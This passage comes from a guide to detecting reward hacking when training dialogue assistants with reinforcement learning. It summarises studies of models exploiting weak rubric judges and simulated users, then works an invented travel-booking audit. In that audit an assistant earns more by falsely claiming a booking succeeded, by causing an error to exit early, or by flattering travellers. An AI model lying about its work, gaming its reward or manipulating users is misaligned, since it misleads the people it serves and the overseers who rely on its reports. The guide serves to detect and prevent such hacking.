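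In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this develops during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak or a strong judge model. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three more capable models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

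The two judges made the same kinds of mistake. Sometimes they accepted half of a two-part requirement, so a criterion such as "states the price and the cancellation deadline" would pass with the price alone. Other times they credited a claim that the answer only implied, or one that was merely on the right topic. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the errors.

A strong judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. With the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong medical judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors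 or other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this imbalance fits the result but doesn't prove what caused it.

A panel of models may share the training judge's biases, so comparisons made by people matter more. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a model to write the next line of everyday conversations. A judge scored how well each line matched the meaning and content of the line a person had written, and these scores rose throughout training. But when two people compared the model's lines with the real ones, they chose the untrained model's line in 36.5% of cases and the trained model's in none. The trained model's lines had become wordy and too agreeable. The test used only 100 conversations, but the fall to zero is too large to be due to chance.

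In other studies, people also rated the trained models higher. In SOTOPIA-RL's role-plays, the scores people gave rose, though by less than the judge's when the reward covered three qualities. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people preferred the trained model's answers in 50.7% of comparisons and the untrained model's in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. These raters were not experts, and the sample was small. Rising judge scores can reflect real improvement, but a developer needs another measure to tell how much of the rise is real.

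### Exploiting the simulated user

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 airline and shop tasks. The same agent also served 31 simulated users. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote very short messages in 29.0% of turns, compared with 1.0% when GPT-4o played the customer. They were also less polite than the simulators, gave less information at once and complained more openly about mistakes. An assistant trained on the simulators would get little practice with vague or irritated customers.

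Simulated users can be harder for an agent than people on some tasks and easier on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 18 of the shop tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0%. The study sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, so luck probably exaggerates both differences. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulator predicted results less accurately for the first group.

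Neither study trained an agent, so they show differences that training could exploit, but not an agent exploiting them. Zhou and colleagues also found that the results of τ-bench's check of the final database often differed from the judgments of the people who had played the customers. These people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some of them may have been wrong, because they couldn't see the database. But the check also rejects valid alternatives to the expected solution, and it can't measure how the conversation felt to the customer.

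### Before training: calculate some returns by hand

W. Bradley Knox and his colleagues collected eight checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). The first to try compares two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way. For a self-driving car, they compared crashing halfway through a drive with staying parked. Seven of the nine published reward functions whose returns they could calculate gave crashing a higher return.

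A dialogue designer can do this with a handful of short conversations. The designer should rank them before calculating any returns, so that the numbers don't influence the ranking. The conversations should also start from the same situation, because the assistant can't choose which traveller it talks to.

The audit below uses invented numbers. The assistant earns 40 points if the flight and hotel are correct and up to 40 more for the simulated traveller's rating, and it loses 1 point per turn. It tries to make both bookings, but the hotel's system returns an error that the traveller can't see.

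| What the assistant does next | Rank by hand | Booking points | Rating points | Turns | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports the error and books another hotel | 1 | 40 | 32 | 18 | 54 |
| Reports the error and stops | 2 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Talks the traveller out of the trip | 3 | 0 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Claims that the booking succeeded | 4 | 0 | 36 | 8 | 28 |

The best conversation has the highest return, but the other three are in reverse order. Knox and colleagues' check on risk tolerance shows why this matters. Suppose that the search for another hotel works with probability p, and that otherwise the assistant reports the failure after 18 turns, for a return of 12 − 18 = −6. Searching is better than lying only if

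54p − 6(1 − p) > 28

which requires p to be above 57%. With a lower chance of finding a room, the assistant earns more by lying. When Knox and colleagues used this method to calculate how many crashes each driving reward would tolerate, none required safer driving than they estimated for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds.

The developer now counts rating points only if the bookings are correct or the assistant has truthfully reported an error, and deducts 60 for a false claim of a booking. The four returns become 54, 5, −9 and −68, whose order matches the ranking. Searching for another hotel is now better than stopping if the chance of success is above about 18%.

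The designer next checks for loops and early exits. To find loops, the designer checks whether the assistant can undo any event rewarded before the end of the conversation and earn the reward again, as it could by confirming the same slots repeatedly. No reward in this example arrives early, so a loop would only lose points. To find early exits, the designer compares the score for each quick way to end the conversation with the score for an honest attempt that usually fails. Quitting can score better, which is how Peng and colleagues' untrained agents learned to "fail fast".

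The repaired reward has such an exit. The assistant can send the hotel a request with an impossible date, receive a genuine error, and truthfully report it on turn 3, for a return of 12 − 3 = 9. An honest attempt that takes 12 turns returns 60 if it succeeds and 0 if it ends with a truthful report of an error. An assistant that succeeds less than 15% of the time would therefore earn more by causing the error. The developer can remove this exit by accepting only errors that follow a valid request.

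Both steps can find only the exploits that somebody thinks of. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that searching for unintended incentives by hand is impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and open conversation is no simpler. A language model can suggest more exploits, but even a long search that finds nothing doesn't prove that none exist.

#### Shaping, discounting and trial and error

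Outcome rewards should be kept in a separate function from shaping rewards, which encourage behaviour the designer expects to help. The penalty per turn in the audit measures an outcome, the traveller's time, whereas a bonus for asking about dates first would be shaping. Of the 19 papers on driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 included shaping. None of the eight they studied closely from these 13 separated the two kinds of reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Unless designers can show that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged, for example by deriving it from a potential function, they should assume it may change that policy.

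To check the discount factor, Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, suggests calculating how many steps it takes for a reward to lose 90% of its value:

steps = log 0.1 / log γ

With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps about 10% of its value after 229 steps. That is enough steps if each one is a turn, but some training programs for language models count every token as a step. The reward for a booking 1,000 tokens later would then keep only 0.004% of its value. For tasks that end, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the task definition, even if the learning algorithm needs some for stability. The designer should therefore calculate the sample returns both without discounting and with the algorithm's discount factor, and check whether their order changes.

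Most designers work by trial and error, adjusting a reward until the trained agent behaves well. Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. In an experiment, experts wrote rewards for a simulated agent that had to find food and water, and 68% chose one that suited the training set-up too closely. One expert tried a reward that led to a mean score of 138,092 with a common learning algorithm, but submitted one that led to 1,031 with the same algorithm. Just over half submitted a reward whose best policy did badly when the food and water were further apart.

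After each change to the reward, the travel company should repeat the ranking by hand and include conversations from harder trips. Training a second model or using a different algorithm can show whether the reward works only in one set-up, but it won't reveal a flaw that affects both set-ups.

Three of the remaining checks only give warnings. A reward may omit something that matters, as this one omits the price. It may also count something twice. For example, travellers who dislike long calls may already give them lower ratings, so the penalty per turn would count the length again. Finally, an incomplete written description of the task, such as one that doesn't define a turn or explain when a conversation ends, suggests that the designer hasn't thought the task through.

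### During training: watch the parts of the reward

A rising total can hide one component that has stopped improving and another that the assistant has learned to exploit. In the invented audit, the developer records these averages per conversation:

| Training step | Booking points | Rating points | Turns | Penalties for false claims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 14 | 16 | −3.0 | 11.0 |
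| 200 | 28 | 24 | 15 | −0.6 | 36.4 |
| 400 | 28 | 34 | 19 | −0.6 | 42.4 |

Up to step 200, the assistant books more trips correctly and in slightly fewer turns. After that, bookings stop improving, conversations grow longer, and the reward rises only because the ratings do. The assistant may have become kinder, or it may have learned to flatter the simulated traveller. The developer reads some transcripts and finds that the assistant now praises the traveller's choice of destination several times per call.

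Knox and colleagues test whether a reward encourages an unwanted behaviour by taking a conversation that contains it, changing as little as possible to remove it, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward is encouraging the behaviour. This works only for behaviour that somebody has noticed, and an assistant that flatters 2% of travellers would be easy to miss because it would hardly change the averages.

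Rubric rewards need a second judge during training to detect reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers every 20 training steps. If the second judge is only stricter, its scores are lower by a constant amount and the two curves still move together. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, that is a sign of reward hacking. The comparison can't reveal a shared bias that training increases.

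Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more of the rubric's requirements the model has absorbed. In all four training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. But the measure can't detect flaws in the rubric. With the strong medical judge, it improved until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

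A reward component that reaches its maximum also deserves attention, because it no longer distinguishes between the answers that get full marks. Small terms such as a length penalty then decide which of those answers training favours. In *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers in a group received full marks on the rubric in 41.2% of groups for one trained model.

### After training: change the judge, the user and the measure

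A new judge should come from a different model family and score some conversations without the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from other families preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they had no rubric, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. A judge from the training judge's family also found that the answers had become worse, but by less. A new judge still can't detect a lie that no transcript exposes, so every judge also needs the booking records.

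The developer should also run the tests with several simulated users. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated user in τ-bench's shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. An agent that does well with only one simulated user has probably learned that user's habits. But similar results across simulated users are weak evidence of how the agent will do with people, because most simulated users are more polite and forthcoming than real customers. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by describing people's habits in one simulated user's prompt. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

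They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones. The test with people should include a measure that training didn't reward. For the travel assistant, the developer could ask travellers after the call when they can still cancel without a fee, and compare their answers with the booking. To finish the invented audit, the developer tests the versions from steps 200 and 400, with 100 people for each:

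| Test | Step 200 | Step 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct bookings, training simulator | 70% | 70% |
| Correct bookings, second simulator | 66% | 61% |
| Average rating out of 1, training simulator | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Average rating out of 1, second simulator | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| People who knew the cancellation deadline | 72 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

Most of the improvement in ratings disappears with the second simulator, and fewer people understand what they have booked. A difference of 17 people out of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the developer should keep the step-200 version and remove the incentive to flatter before training further.

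Even this test could miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If 2% of travellers are susceptible, there is a 13% chance that a random group of 100 testers contains none. The developer can look for targeting more directly by giving the assistant pairs of conversations that differ only in how trusting or dependent the traveller seems, and comparing its replies. That would detect targeting based on those traits, but not on a cue that the developer hasn't thought to vary.
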